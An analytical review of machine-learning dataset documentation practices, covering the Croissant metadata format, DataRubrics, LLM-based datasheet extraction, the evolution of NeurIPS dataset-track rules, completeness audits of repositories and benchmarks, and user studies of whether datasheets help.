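MLCommons published version 1.1 of the Croissant metadata format on 29 January 2026. Its main addition is guidance for recording provenance with PROV-O, an existing web standard. A record can list the original data, the activity that changed them, and the person or program responsible. For example, the record for ImageNet-C, a dataset of deliberately damaged ImageNet pictures, lists ImageNet as the source and "Corruption Transformation" as the activity. This identifies the parent dataset, but a user would need more detail to recreate the damage.

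Other additions include standard codes for permitted uses, such as non-commercial use, and support for multidimensional arrays. A company could use the codes to mark its designs as available for research only, and the arrays could hold a simulated flow field. An engineer could also record a solver run as an activity and the solver as the software responsible, but the format doesn't require this. MLCommons leaves it to whoever reads a record to interpret terms from outside vocabularies, so one program might check a usage restriction that another ignores.

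Support for Croissant has grown quickly since Benjelloun and Mattson (2024) announced the format in a Google post on 6 March 2024. Akhtar and colleagues counted more than 400,000 datasets with Croissant records on Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML that year. By February 2026, MLCommons (2026) put the total at 700,000. The machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch can load these datasets, and Google Dataset Search lets users filter for them. The data-publishing system Dataverse also supports Croissant, and CKAN, whose software runs many data portals, has released a plugin for it.

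These totals mostly measure adoption by repositories. To support Croissant, the repositories added fields to metadata they already held. Software can convert much of that metadata without the author's help, so the count of 700,000 datasets doesn't show that their makers documented them. The NeurIPS conference has required Croissant metadata for new dataset papers since 2025, which puts more of the work on authors.

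### Scoring documentation with DataRubrics

Winata and colleagues object that a complete description can still describe a poor dataset. Conference checklists often accept "yes", "no" or "N/A", and datasheets have no criteria for judging the answers. Their alternative, DataRubrics, is a set of criteria for assessing papers that introduce datasets. It has ten dimensions:

- data sources, and whether people or models produced the content;
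- the annotators and their expertise;
- novelty, including whether the dataset is new, translated or derived;
- how fully the authors document the dataset's creation;
- the dataset's use in training or evaluating models;
- the guidelines given to annotators;
- quality assurance;
- coverage of human languages;
- coverage of other notations, such as those for molecules;
- availability of the code used to build the dataset.

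The assessor assigns categories instead of a single mark out of ten, and more than one category can apply. For instance, a dataset with both human and machine labels is assigned both categories. The assessor must give a reason for each judgment and point to the relevant part of the paper. People and language models use the same criteria, but a model must return its answers in a fixed structure so that software can collect them.

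Winata and colleagues applied the method both automatically and manually. For the automatic assessment, one program extracted the text of conference papers and another picked out those about datasets. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, then assessed up to 100 papers per year from each group of conferences. For the manual assessment, experts judged 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets track between 2022 and 2024. One expert assessed each paper and a second checked the result.

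The automatic results showed that guidelines, quality checks and model-generated datasets were becoming more common at several conferences. Among the NeurIPS submissions, accepted and rejected papers were about equally likely to report guidelines for data collection. Winata and colleagues took this as a sign that the conference's policy worked even on rejected papers. It could equally mean that this part of the assessment does little to separate good submissions from bad.

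The human assessments were less reliable than might be expected from the two-stage check. The team re-examined 100 of them with the help of GPT-4.1 mini's answers and found that 26% were wrong. Many of the errors involved treating human annotations as model-generated, a mistake the model also made. The true error rate could be higher, because a check guided by the model's answers may miss mistakes that the person and the model both made.

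DataRubrics is a stricter test of documentation and is useful for reviewers who have little time, but it also falls short of measuring the quality of data. Assessors must rely strictly on what the paper contains, so a team gets credit for reporting a quality check whether or not the check worked. If a paper on car aerodynamics described a validation procedure, an assessor could record that fact but would not compare the drag figures with wind-tunnel measurements.

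### Whether software should write the documentation

Gebru and colleagues want people to write datasheets themselves because the work makes them reconsider their choices. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues instead built a tool that uses a language model to find the needed information in published papers, because many scientific datasets already have a paper that contains much of it, scattered through the prose.

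The tool divides a paper into passages and turns its tables into sentences. For each question, it retrieves the most relevant passages and instructs a language model to answer from those alone. Further prompts refine the answer or sort it into a category, such as whether the annotators were the authors, outsiders or paid online workers. The team tested the tool on 12 papers from two data journals, using GPT-3.5 and Flan-UL2, and compared the answers with descriptions the team had written by hand.

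| Information | GPT-3.5 correct | Flan-UL2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 100% | 100% |
| Recommended data splits | 83.33% | 100% |
| Possible bias | 83.33% | 75% |
| Place and time of collection | 41.67% | 41.67% |
| Validation of labels | 41.67% | 33.33% |
| Licence | 8.33% | 25% |
| Average over all items | 81.21% | 69.13% |

On the licence question, GPT-3.5 answered correctly for only one of the 12 papers and Flan-UL2 for three. The models often confused the dataset's licence with the licence of the article describing it. They also sometimes gave the authors' affiliations and the publication date as the place and time of collection. These errors are dangerous because the answers look plausible and do appear in the paper. The averages also need some care, since models got credit for recognising that a paper lacked the information.

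The more recent DataRubrics study is more encouraging because GPT-4.1 mini helped expose human errors, though the study didn't repeat the licence test. All three models are well behind those available in late 2026, so current systems would probably make fewer mistakes, but they still won't recover information that the authors never wrote down.

This supports the case for writing documentation by hand. So does the timing, because an extraction tool works on a finished paper, after the dataset's makers have made their choices. One Google team spent about 20 hours on a Data Card for a translation dataset, and the questions led the team to rethink parts of the design. Hutchinson and colleagues add that computer logs can often show what a team did, but the people involved have to explain why.

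Those who favour automation can reply that careful reflection is rare in practice. The Google teams that copied old cards, including their mistakes, were also writing by hand. Many datasets' makers have moved on, and without an extracted description those datasets may have none. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, prefers interactive tools to full automation because automated documents often contain errors, but considers a low-quality document better than nothing. An extraction tool can also list what a draft paper leaves out while there is still time to add it.

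The two sides conflict less when questions are separated by type. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend automating factual answers, such as a dataset's size and statistics, when a program is more accurate than a person. Their readers objected strongly to automating answers that contain assumptions or reasons. Croissant's editing tool divides the work similarly, inferring the file structure from uploaded data and guiding people through the responsible-AI fields.

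### Extensions for particular needs

Some researchers have kept the datasheet and added questions for their own field. Appel proposes four about security:

- whether the dataset's purpose makes it a likely target;
- whether its makers took measures against attacks during processing;
- whether there is a list of known successful attacks;
- whether the makers will issue security updates.

The answers would warn users about a compromised dataset, but describing its defences publicly could also help an attacker. Appel acknowledges this risk and hasn't yet tested whether the questions improve security.

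*Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (Fröhling, Sen and colleagues, 2023) adapts datasheets for data from online platforms. It matches datasheet questions to the kinds of error that survey researchers look for, and adds questions where there were gaps. The final list has 42 questions and comes with a manual. The questions cover measurement, such as whether a post is good evidence of the attitude a researcher wants to study, and representation, such as how a platform's users differ from the population of interest. They also cover how a dataset's makers combined several annotations into one label, which would have been useful to document for ImageNet.

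*Artificial Intelligence Dataset* (2025) is a template for manufacturers from the Industrial Digital Twin Association (IDTA), which publishes standard descriptions of industrial equipment and its data. The compulsory fields cover a dataset's identifier, version, contact person, storage location, size and file type. Optional fields cover labels, statistics, the sensors used, conditions such as air temperature, and whether the data are real, synthetic or mixed. According to the introduction, the template also includes a creation date and a history of the models trained on the data, but the detailed field lists contain neither.

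The template's fields on sensors and surroundings improve on a general datasheet for factory measurements, but they help less with simulations. The template groups these fields under "boundary conditions", a term that CFD engineers use for settings of the simulation. It has a general field for additional information, but no specific one for the solver, mesh or convergence criterion. A simulated dataset could therefore satisfy the template with little more about its origin than the optional label "synthetic".

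## Conference rules and audits of what authors supply

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, reviews dataset papers in a separate track, and its organisers have steadily tightened the track's documentation requirements since 2021. Other researchers have audited datasets, many of which predate those rules, to find out how much of the expected information their authors supplied.

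### The NeurIPS rules from 2021 to 2025

NeurIPS set up its Datasets and Benchmarks track because researchers had little incentive to publish on data. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, reported that fewer than five accepted papers a year proposed a new dataset. This was partly because the conference's reviewing guidelines suited algorithms better than data. Dataset reviewers have to check other things, such as how the makers collected the data and whether it will stay available.

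Documentation was compulsory from the start, but authors could choose its form. In the first call for papers, NeurIPS (2021) required the makers of a new dataset to submit:

- documentation of the dataset and its intended uses;
- a link through which reviewers could get the data;
- a statement accepting responsibility if the dataset violated anyone's rights;
- a plan for hosting, licensing and maintenance.

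The organisers recommended datasheets, nutrition labels, data statements and accountability frameworks, and they made complete documentation one of the criteria for judging papers. They threatened desk rejection (rejection without review) only for authors who restricted access to their data without good reason. NeurIPS (2022) kept these requirements for the second year.

The wording became stricter in the third year, when NeurIPS (2023) told authors to document datasets "via structured templates (e.g. TODO)". The "TODO" was an unfilled placeholder, and it was still there in 2024. The page listed the usual recommended formats elsewhere but did not specify which template, if any, was compulsory.

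The 2024 call was also the first to mention Croissant, the machine-readable metadata format, but it was unclear whether authors had to use it. One paragraph encouraged its use, while another listed a link to a Croissant record among the things authors "must include" (NeurIPS, 2024). The track's chairs later described the rule as encouragement. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, recall that the software was still at an early stage and that many authors found the process burdensome. By 2025 the main repositories could generate the file automatically, so the chairs made it compulsory.

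That year's rules also had stronger penalties. NeurIPS (2025) allowed desk rejection if reviewers could not get the data or code without a personal request to the authors, and warned that an invalid Croissant file could also lead to desk rejection. But the 2025 call, unlike earlier ones, has no list of required documents, and it does not mention datasheets. Authors could satisfy the metadata rule with Croissant's core fields alone, without describing how they had collected their data.

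### What authors supplied in 2025

The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, up from 987 two years earlier, according to *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). Most accepted papers eventually had the required metadata, but the initial submissions lacked a licence in 11.9% of cases, a description in 4.9% and a web address in 3.5%. Licences were probably missing most often because an author has to choose one, whereas a repository can fill in an address. Few authors used Croissant's responsible-AI fields, which were still optional.

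The organisers then sent out an anonymous survey, which 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered. Among the authors, 63% thought the hosting and metadata rules raised standards. Among the reviewers, 69% found the automatic metadata reports useful, but 11% had judged the submission from the paper alone, without inspecting the data.

Fewer than 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers answered the survey. People who reply to a survey about reviewing are probably more conscientious than average, so the share who never opened the data may well be higher among all reviewers than the 11% in the survey. The survey also doesn't show whether anyone reads the metadata after publication, when it matters most. An audit of the documents can't show this either, because a datasheet looks the same whether or not anyone has read it.

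### The 2026 rules

NeurIPS (2026) renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets and made some of the responsible-AI fields compulsory. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, explain that the chairs chose a minimal set together with the team behind the Croissant extension. Repositories do not fill in these fields, so authors have to add them. In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) lists the following subjects:

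- the data's limitations, including uses the authors advise against;
- known or suspected biases;
- personal or sensitive information;
- suitable uses, with evidence that the data measure what they are supposed to measure;
- possible good and bad effects on society;
- whether any of the data are synthetic;
- the datasets from which this one derives;
- how the authors collected, processed and labelled the data.

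The last item covers much of what a datasheet does, including the collection period and the instructions to annotators. NeurIPS (2026) confirms in its answers to authors' questions that the rules also apply to synthetic datasets. For these, the guidelines suggest recording the generator, or the seeds or prompts given to it. An engineer could name a solver there, but there is no specific field for the mesh or the convergence criterion.

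| Problem | Possible consequence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Responsible-AI fields are missing | A flag during review, and possibly rejection |
| The Croissant file is invalid, or reviewers cannot get the data | Desk rejection |
| The authors change the dataset after the deadline and so invalidate the reviews | Removal from the conference or proceedings |
| An accepted dataset is not public by the deadline for final papers | Removal from the conference and proceedings |

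The organisers have discretion over these penalties, so a missing field does not automatically lead to rejection. Authors can test their file with an online validator before submitting. NeurIPS lists four checks: the file is valid JSON (a common text format for data), it follows the Croissant schema, it contains all the required responsible-AI fields, and a program can load records from it in a reasonable time. These checks do not assess whether the entries are accurate or informative, so a file that gives only "none known" under biases could pass all four.

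It is hard to tell how much the rules themselves have improved documentation. They applied to everyone in the track at once, so there is no comparison group. In 2025 the organisers also changed the reviewing process, while repositories were making Croissant files easier to produce.

The responsible-AI fields are a better test of the requirement's effect than the core fields, because few authors filled them in when they were optional and repositories still don't fill them in automatically. If nearly all the 2026 submissions contain them, the requirement is the most likely reason. That wouldn't show whether the answers are good. Someone would have to grade them without knowing the year, ideally alongside answers from a similar conference that had no such rule.

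### An audit of four repositories

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) examined 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They first published the work at a 2023 conference, so the documentation they examined predates the stricter NeurIPS rules.

Their checklist has 39 fields, most of them adapted from the datasheet. For each field, the auditors read the web page from which users download the dataset and recorded 1 if they could find the information, 0 if they could not, and "not applicable" if the field did not suit the dataset. The completeness score is the average over the applicable fields:

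$$C = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} v_i$$

where *A* is the set of applicable fields, |*A*| is the number of them, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the 1 or 0 for field *i*. The same kind of average, taken across datasets, gives a score for a single field.

Very few datasets scored above 50%. The section on uses was the most complete, followed by motivation, while collection and processing came last.

| Information | Datasets that supplied it |
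|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the dataset | 95% |
| Description of the examples | 92% |
| Number of examples | 90% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the makers acquired the data | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling | 39% |
| Collection period | 19% |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 8% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |

Dataset documentation is most complete on details that help attract users and least complete on those that would help users decide whether to trust the data. Only about one in five datasets had a documented collection period, which users need to tell how old the data are.

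Much of the variation came from the repositories' forms. Every OpenML and UC Irvine page listed a licence, compared with 48% of the Hugging Face pages. Statistics about the data appeared on every Kaggle and OpenML page and on none of the others. When a repository has a field for an item, authors or software tend to fill it in, so a repository may improve documentation more easily than a conference can.

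The scores probably understate how much the datasets' makers had documented. Rondina and colleagues read only the download pages, so a collection procedure described only in an accompanying paper did not count. They justify this choice by saying that people get the data from those pages. Choosing datasets by popularity also favoured older ones, made when fewer people expected documentation.

No dataset earned a point in six of the 39 fields, but some of these zeros are not really failings. One of the six fields was for an erratum, a published list of corrections, which a dataset does not need if nobody has found an error in it. Three others were for statistical extras, such as plots of pairs of variables, that few users would miss. Each of these fields counts as much as the one for describing how the makers collected the data.

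### How poor answers can earn a high score

A completeness score may mean little, as an imaginary dataset of 5,000 simulated cars shows. The example uses a ten-field checklist to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Field | Answer on the dataset's page | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Research on vehicles" | 1 |
| Creators | A university laboratory | 1 |
| Number of examples | 5,000 | 1 |
| Collection | "CFD simulation" | 1 |
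| Processing | "We cleaned the data" | 1 |
| Recommended uses | "Machine learning" | 1 |
| Collection period | Blank | 0 |
| Uses to avoid | Blank | 0 |
| Consent | No people in the data | Not applicable |
| Risk of identifying people | No people in the data | Not applicable |

Eight fields apply and six of them have an answer, so the score is 6/8, or 75%. An auditor who counted the last two fields as missing, even though they do not apply, would get 6/10, or 60%.

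A score of 75% is excellent by the standards of the real audit, yet an engineer would learn almost nothing from this page. The page could also be wrong. If the solver failed on 400 of the cars and the makers left placeholder values in the drag column, only 4,600 examples would have usable labels, but the score would still be 75%.

A second laboratory might describe its solver, mesh, convergence criterion and failed runs at length, count its examples correctly and warn against unsuitable uses. If it left out the purpose, creators, recommended uses and collection period, it would score 4/8, or 50%, even though most engineers would prefer its dataset to the first laboratory's.

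Scores also depend on the auditor. A strict one might give no credit for "We cleaned the data", lowering the first dataset's score to 5/8, or 62.5%. Auditors can also make mistakes, as the DataRubrics experts did in their assessments. Auditors therefore often have two people score the same documents and report how well they agree. Rondina and colleagues published the principles they followed when reading the pages, but they give no agreement figure and acknowledge that they did not test the checklist for consistency.

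### An audit of 16 evaluation resources

In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) used a finer scale and two raters. They audited 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. A resource got 0 if the information was absent, 1 if the documentation mentioned it, and 2 if a user could inspect or apply it, for instance through a metadata field or a written scoring rule. They searched papers, dataset cards and code repositories, and kept the highest score that any of these supported.

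| Subject | Average score out of 2 | Scored 1 or 2 | Scored 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content came from | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| How scoring treats valid alternative answers | 1.44 | 75% | 68.8% |
| Intended users or settings | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Metadata on sources or places | 0.69 | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Who the annotators were | 0.56 | 56.2% | 0% |
| Conventions for spelling, dates and units | 0.31 | 25% | 6.2% |

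Nayeem and Rafiei distinguish the origin of a benchmark's data from the people its scores are supposed to be about. A medical benchmark's documentation may fully explain that its questions come from professional examinations, but someone choosing software for a rural clinic would still not know whether a high score means anything there.

However, the zero for intended users partly reflects the scale. A web address is easy to inspect, but it is less obvious what an inspectable statement of intended users would look like. Most readers may need only a plain prose description of those users.

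The raters were two doctoral students, one of them an author of the paper. They made 96 decisions each and agreed on 95. Nayeem and Rafiei report a Cohen's kappa of 0.984, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of decisions on which the raters agreed, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each rater used each score. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this audit the raters would have agreed by chance on about a third of the decisions, so agreement on 95 out of 96 is very good.

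The two students had settled beforehand on how to interpret the criteria, which helped them score consistently. Their matching scores are strong evidence that other people could apply the scale in the same way, but no evidence that the documentation is accurate. Two people can agree that a benchmark's page describes its annotators without checking the description.

A clearly documented scoring rule is not necessarily a good one. Nayeem and Rafiei tested the official scorer for DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, by rewriting correct answers with a different spelling, date format or time format. Under exact matching, the score for these answers fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 36 to 92 percentage points, but even the low end is a large penalty for a change in spelling or format.

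### Weak parts of well-documented collections

One set of documents often covers a collection whose parts differ in quality, so Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited each language separately in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. They examined the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of datasets that developers use to make language models refuse harmful requests or to detect abusive text. They assessed 25 language parts from 21 resources on 31 fields and, where possible, checked the released files against the accompanying papers.

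Their clearest case is UbuntuGuard, a 2026 resource in ten African languages. Every language went through the same process of machine translation and checking, with 70 as the lowest acceptable score for translation quality.

| Material | Swahili | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.99 | 93.31 |
| Policy documents | 93.30 | 66.37 |

The simple average of these four scores is 87.5, comfortably above the threshold. A reader who saw only that average would not know that the Hausa policy documents had failed the makers' own test. The makers published the low score, but they still released the documents in a resource they presented as covering its ten languages comparably.

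The auditors found other gaps only when they looked at the files. The paper on TukaBench, another safety benchmark, describes 986 Hausa items, but the public release had 300. A completeness score would still give the authors credit for stating the number of examples.

Agreement among annotators can vary just as much within a collection. AfriHate, a set of labelled social-media posts, has a kappa of 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili. Only six of the 25 language parts had a published agreement figure of their own. One dataset's makers gave a single figure for all its languages, which could hide a difference like AfriHate's.

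The lowest kappa was 0.13, for the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, a collection of hateful and extreme passages. It measures agreement among the annotators who labelled those passages as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, not among the auditors. The annotators agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. If two annotators would agree on half the passages by chance, a kappa of 0.13 means that they agreed on 56.5%. A model trained on such labels would, in many cases, learn one annotator's opinion where another would have disagreed.

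XTREMESPEECH is otherwise among the best-documented datasets in the audit. Its makers recruited local fact-checkers as annotators, published a full data statement and openly discussed the low figure. Onuoha and colleagues think that the categories, designed for comparing countries, do not match distinctions that Kenyan annotators share. That is plausible, though kappa can also be low because most passages fall into one category, which makes chance agreement high. Even the figure for Kenya is not really a figure for Swahili, since only about 8% of the passages are purely in that language.

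One person audited each language part, and although the authors reviewed doubtful cases together, they report no measure of agreement between auditors. This weakness affects the severity ratings for each gap more than the translation scores and item counts.

The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines require a separate Croissant file for each dataset in a collection, but a dataset that has several languages in one release may still need only one file, with one answer on limitations for all of them. Onuoha and colleagues want dataset makers to support claims of coverage for each language separately. The engineering equivalent would be to report the number of failed simulations and the error against measurements for each type of design, so that good results for saloon cars could not hide poor ones for vans.

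## Interviews and user studies: why people document data, and whether it helps

An audit can show that a dataset's makers left out the collection period or the uses to avoid, but researchers have to talk to people or watch them work to find out why. Three of the most detailed studies that do this date from mid-2020, before NeurIPS had a dataset track and before Croissant existed, so working habits may have changed since.

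### Practitioners at one company fill in a datasheet

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 14 people on four teams at a large international technology company. Most were data scientists, machine-learning scientists or software engineers. After a first interview, each person received a 15-page form with 51 datasheet questions and a good example of a finished datasheet. The researchers asked them to answer the questions for a dataset they had worked with recently, and then interviewed them again.

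Of the 11 datasheets the researchers analysed, only one had detailed answers throughout. Its author spent five to six hours on it, one or two answering the questions and the rest noting where the company already kept the information. Other people took between 30 minutes and three hours. Many answered only the first part of a question. For example, when asked whether and how the team would support older versions, they often wrote only "Yes".

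Part of the difficulty was that no one person knew all the answers. People who trained models had received finished data and often couldn't say how it was collected. Engineers closer to the source knew about collection but struggled with the questions on processing and labels. When people didn't know an answer, they usually left it blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one person checked an answer with someone else. They might have asked more often in their normal work. Even so, one likely reason the audits found so little about collection is that the person who fills in the form may not know how the data was collected.

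Participants were more resistant to the questions about uses. Five wrote that there were no tasks to avoid, and others listed only what company rules prohibited. One objected that they could not predict the future. Most wanted to learn from documentation whether they were allowed to use a dataset, and gave less thought to whether using it was a good idea. Few connected the questions with fairness or harm until the interviewer raised the subject.

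These teams kept records in wikis, slides, emails and notebooks. Several people thought the best documentation for a dataset was the code that produced it. One team had already written its own short form for recording provenance, after someone trained a model on data whose origin nobody had documented. That incident seems to have persuaded the team more than any general argument for documentation.

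People asked for a form that would skip irrelevant questions, offer menus of answers, and fill in as much as possible automatically. Heger and colleagues didn't simply adopt this list, because full automation would remove the reason to reflect. They proposed seven requirements for future forms:

- explain how each question relates to possible harm, and what to do about it;
- make the work worthwhile, for instance by letting a finished form speed up internal approval;
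- adapt the questions to the dataset and its intended distribution;
- automate simple facts but leave judgments to people;
- state who the readers are;
- use a standard format, kept in one place;
- build the form into the tools people already use.

Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. They gave every participant the full list of questions at once, whereas Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the list and answering it in stages. Ten of the 14 participants also chose streaming datasets, which grow continuously and which datasheets were not designed for. One participant pointed out that data collection had begun when the company was founded. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, also co-wrote "Datasheets for Datasets" with Gebru, though the results are not very favorable to it.

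### An experiment with and without a datasheet

In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested datasheets on people who use data. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a request from a fictional jewellery chain. The chain wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. The engineers also received 171 photographs of faces, of which 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white.

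Boyd randomly assigned 11 of the engineers to receive a datasheet as well. According to the datasheet, the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and the people in them had not necessarily consented. All the engineers then spent about 25 minutes making a plan while thinking aloud. The interview questions that followed became gradually more direct, ending with one about ethical or legal issues.

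| When the engineer first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The datasheet group did better during the task, at 64% against 33%. With so few people, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour about 15% of the time. But four of the seven engineers raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, so chance is less likely to explain the whole difference.

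Datasheets did not change whether engineers could think of a problem when asked. All 12 engineers without a datasheet had named a problem by the end, and the only person who never did had a datasheet but didn't open it. The datasheet apparently reminded engineers, at a useful moment, of concerns that most of them already had. A direct question might do much the same with far less effort, and Boyd suggests that companies try it.

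The experiment doesn't show whether datasheets lead to better decisions, because too few people made decisions during the task to allow a comparison. Boyd also wanted to time when each person first noticed an issue, but often couldn't determine the exact moment. The finding that people with datasheets noticed issues "earlier" therefore refers to the stage of the session rather than to measured time.

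In the transcripts, one engineer learned from the datasheet that each face was centred in its picture, and realised that shop cameras would not supply images like that. Another read that nobody had analysed the dataset's possible impact on the people in it, and began to feel uneasy about using their faces. At the company that Heger and colleagues studied, one person had dismissed the question about impact as pointless speculation. An answer that seems useless to the person writing it can still matter to a reader, even if it only says that no analysis was done.

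The conditions favoured the datasheet. Boyd wrote it carefully for a dataset with deliberate faults, and it mentioned some of them outright. Heger and colleagues found that people with little time write much worse datasheets. Boyd also judged the results from screen recordings that showed who had a datasheet. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when engineers in both groups may have been unusually alert to racial bias.

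### Who gets credit for work on data

Engineers at the company often described documentation as a distraction from their real work. "My job is to ship stuff," one told Heger and colleagues. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) found the same problem on a much larger scale in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, for which they interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were applying AI in fields such as health, farming and conservation. New models brought publications, citations and jobs, while careful work on data was slow and hard for others to see.

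People who record data in the field often have even less reason to be careful. One health worker in India explained that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the data's quality. Higher pay does not fully solve the problem, because in a few projects high payments led collectors to gather too many examples of one kind.

Eleven of the 53 interviewees described failures that began with poor documentation between organisations. One robotics project lost four months of medical data because metadata were missing and collaborators had changed the data's structure without understanding it. By contrast, a team studying fish farming saved much of a rare ocean dataset because its field notes were thorough, down to the time of a lunch break.

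Poor documentation was the least common of the four main causes that Sambasivan and colleagues identified. More than half of the interviewees had trouble with unpredictable conditions in the field, such as cameras that moved in the wind, and 43.4% with a lack of specialist knowledge. A datasheet would not have prevented most of those failures. The figures also come from the interviewees' own accounts, because the pandemic kept the researchers from watching them work.

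### Benefits reported by adopters

Teams at Google that wrote Data Cards reported finding ways to improve their datasets, such as agreeing on labelling vocabulary while they were still defining the problem. But Pushkarna and colleagues helped them write the cards, so some of the benefit may have come from working with interested specialists. Teams that got nothing from a card would also have had less to report.

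Their less flattering observations are more convincing. When they brought together 30 experts from 16 teams, nobody could name an example of excellent documentation, though the experts readily gave examples of bad documentation. Dataset makers tended to imagine readers with deep technical knowledge and experience of similar data, but only a few actual readers fitted that description.

### Newer evidence

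Work from 2025 and 2026 broadly supports the older studies and adds a warning about what readers can do with the information they get. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) watched 15 experienced data users work with the Wikimedia Foundation's published counts of visits to Wikipedia pages by country. The foundation alters these counts slightly to protect visitors' privacy. One version rounds each count up to the next 100, and another adds random noise under a mathematical scheme called differential privacy.

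The researchers wrote documentation for both versions and revised it with advice from five experts. Participants readily used simple figures for the uncertainty in one count, but struggled to work out the uncertainty of several counts combined. With the rounded data, one count can be up to 99 too high, so the sum of ten can be up to 990 too high. Several participants also wrongly believed that the noisy data, being more useful, must offer weaker privacy. Triedman and colleagues recommend tools that calculate combined uncertainty automatically. Everyone in their study had documentation, so the study can't show how people would have managed without it.

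The form of a document may also matter. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites evaluations in which people found information faster and did better on tasks with cards than with narrative documents. Those cards described AI systems, not datasets, and were compared only with other documents. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) still describes machine-learning documentation as inconsistent, incomplete and short of organisational support. It bases this on earlier studies, so it adds little independent confirmation.

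### Reasons for resistance, and replies

The objection about time is partly right. Writing a datasheet takes only an hour or two, compared with months of collecting data, but most of the benefit goes to people other than the writer. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) recommends starting while data collection is still under way, when people remember what they did. Dataset makers would also save some time themselves. Employees told Heger and colleagues that coworkers glance at a wiki page and then book a meeting, and several hoped that a datasheet would spare them these meetings, though it would have to be better than the wiki to do so.

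Datasheets can increase legal exposure or reduce it. Gebru and colleagues recognised that a published datasheet might reveal a trade secret or a doubtful source. Inside a company, a datasheet can also protect people. One engineer hoped that datasheets would let colleagues use data without fear of a disciplinary committee, and others wanted the form to cover more legal matters. A company could keep a full internal version and publish a shorter one, but outsiders would have to trust the company about what it left out. All but two of the people in the company study described datasets for internal use, so the study provides little evidence about the risks of publishing.

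Dataset makers who don't know who will read their documentation tend to write for themselves and leave out definitions that a stranger would need. An obvious remedy is to name the intended readers and have one of them try the document. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue that useful documentation depends on people reflecting together on how they produced the data. Reflecting together would also help at the technology company, where knowledge was divided among people and nearly everyone filled in the form alone.

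Lack of credit is the hardest problem to solve with a better form. Sambasivan and colleagues want employers to count documentation towards promotion and conferences to make it compulsory, which NeurIPS has since done in part. Attitudes to data may also be improving, although people can value data without valuing documentation. Orr and Crawford (2024) quote a creator of the WorldStrat dataset who believes that data now drive progress in machine learning more than algorithms do.

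Organisations could also require documentation instead of rewarding it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that they should not admit any training dataset to a registry without a datasheet. This rule would probably prevent blank datasheets but not poor answers. One employee told Heger and colleagues that someone could finish a datasheet with very little information "and still be okay". A registry would need someone to read the answers and send the bad ones back.

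### What a stronger experiment would measure

Boyd's experiment is a good model, but it needs more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For the shares in Boyd's results, 7/11 and 4/12, *n* is about 39. If the true difference were half as large, the study would need about four times as many people. Participants should come from several organisations, since one company's habits may not be typical.

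Two extra groups would help to explain any effect. One would get a typical datasheet, with short answers and gaps, instead of an excellent one. The other would get only a one-sentence reminder to consider whether the data suit the task. If this second group did as well as the people with datasheets, the benefit would come from the reminder rather than the information.

User studies should mainly measure what people do with the data. In engineering, researchers could hand out a table in which failed compressor designs have an efficiency of 0, and check who removes those rows before training a surrogate model. They could then compare the models' errors on held-out designs. Some people should get a sound dataset, because an engineer who distrusts all data would otherwise appear the most careful. Whoever scores the work should not know which documents each person had.

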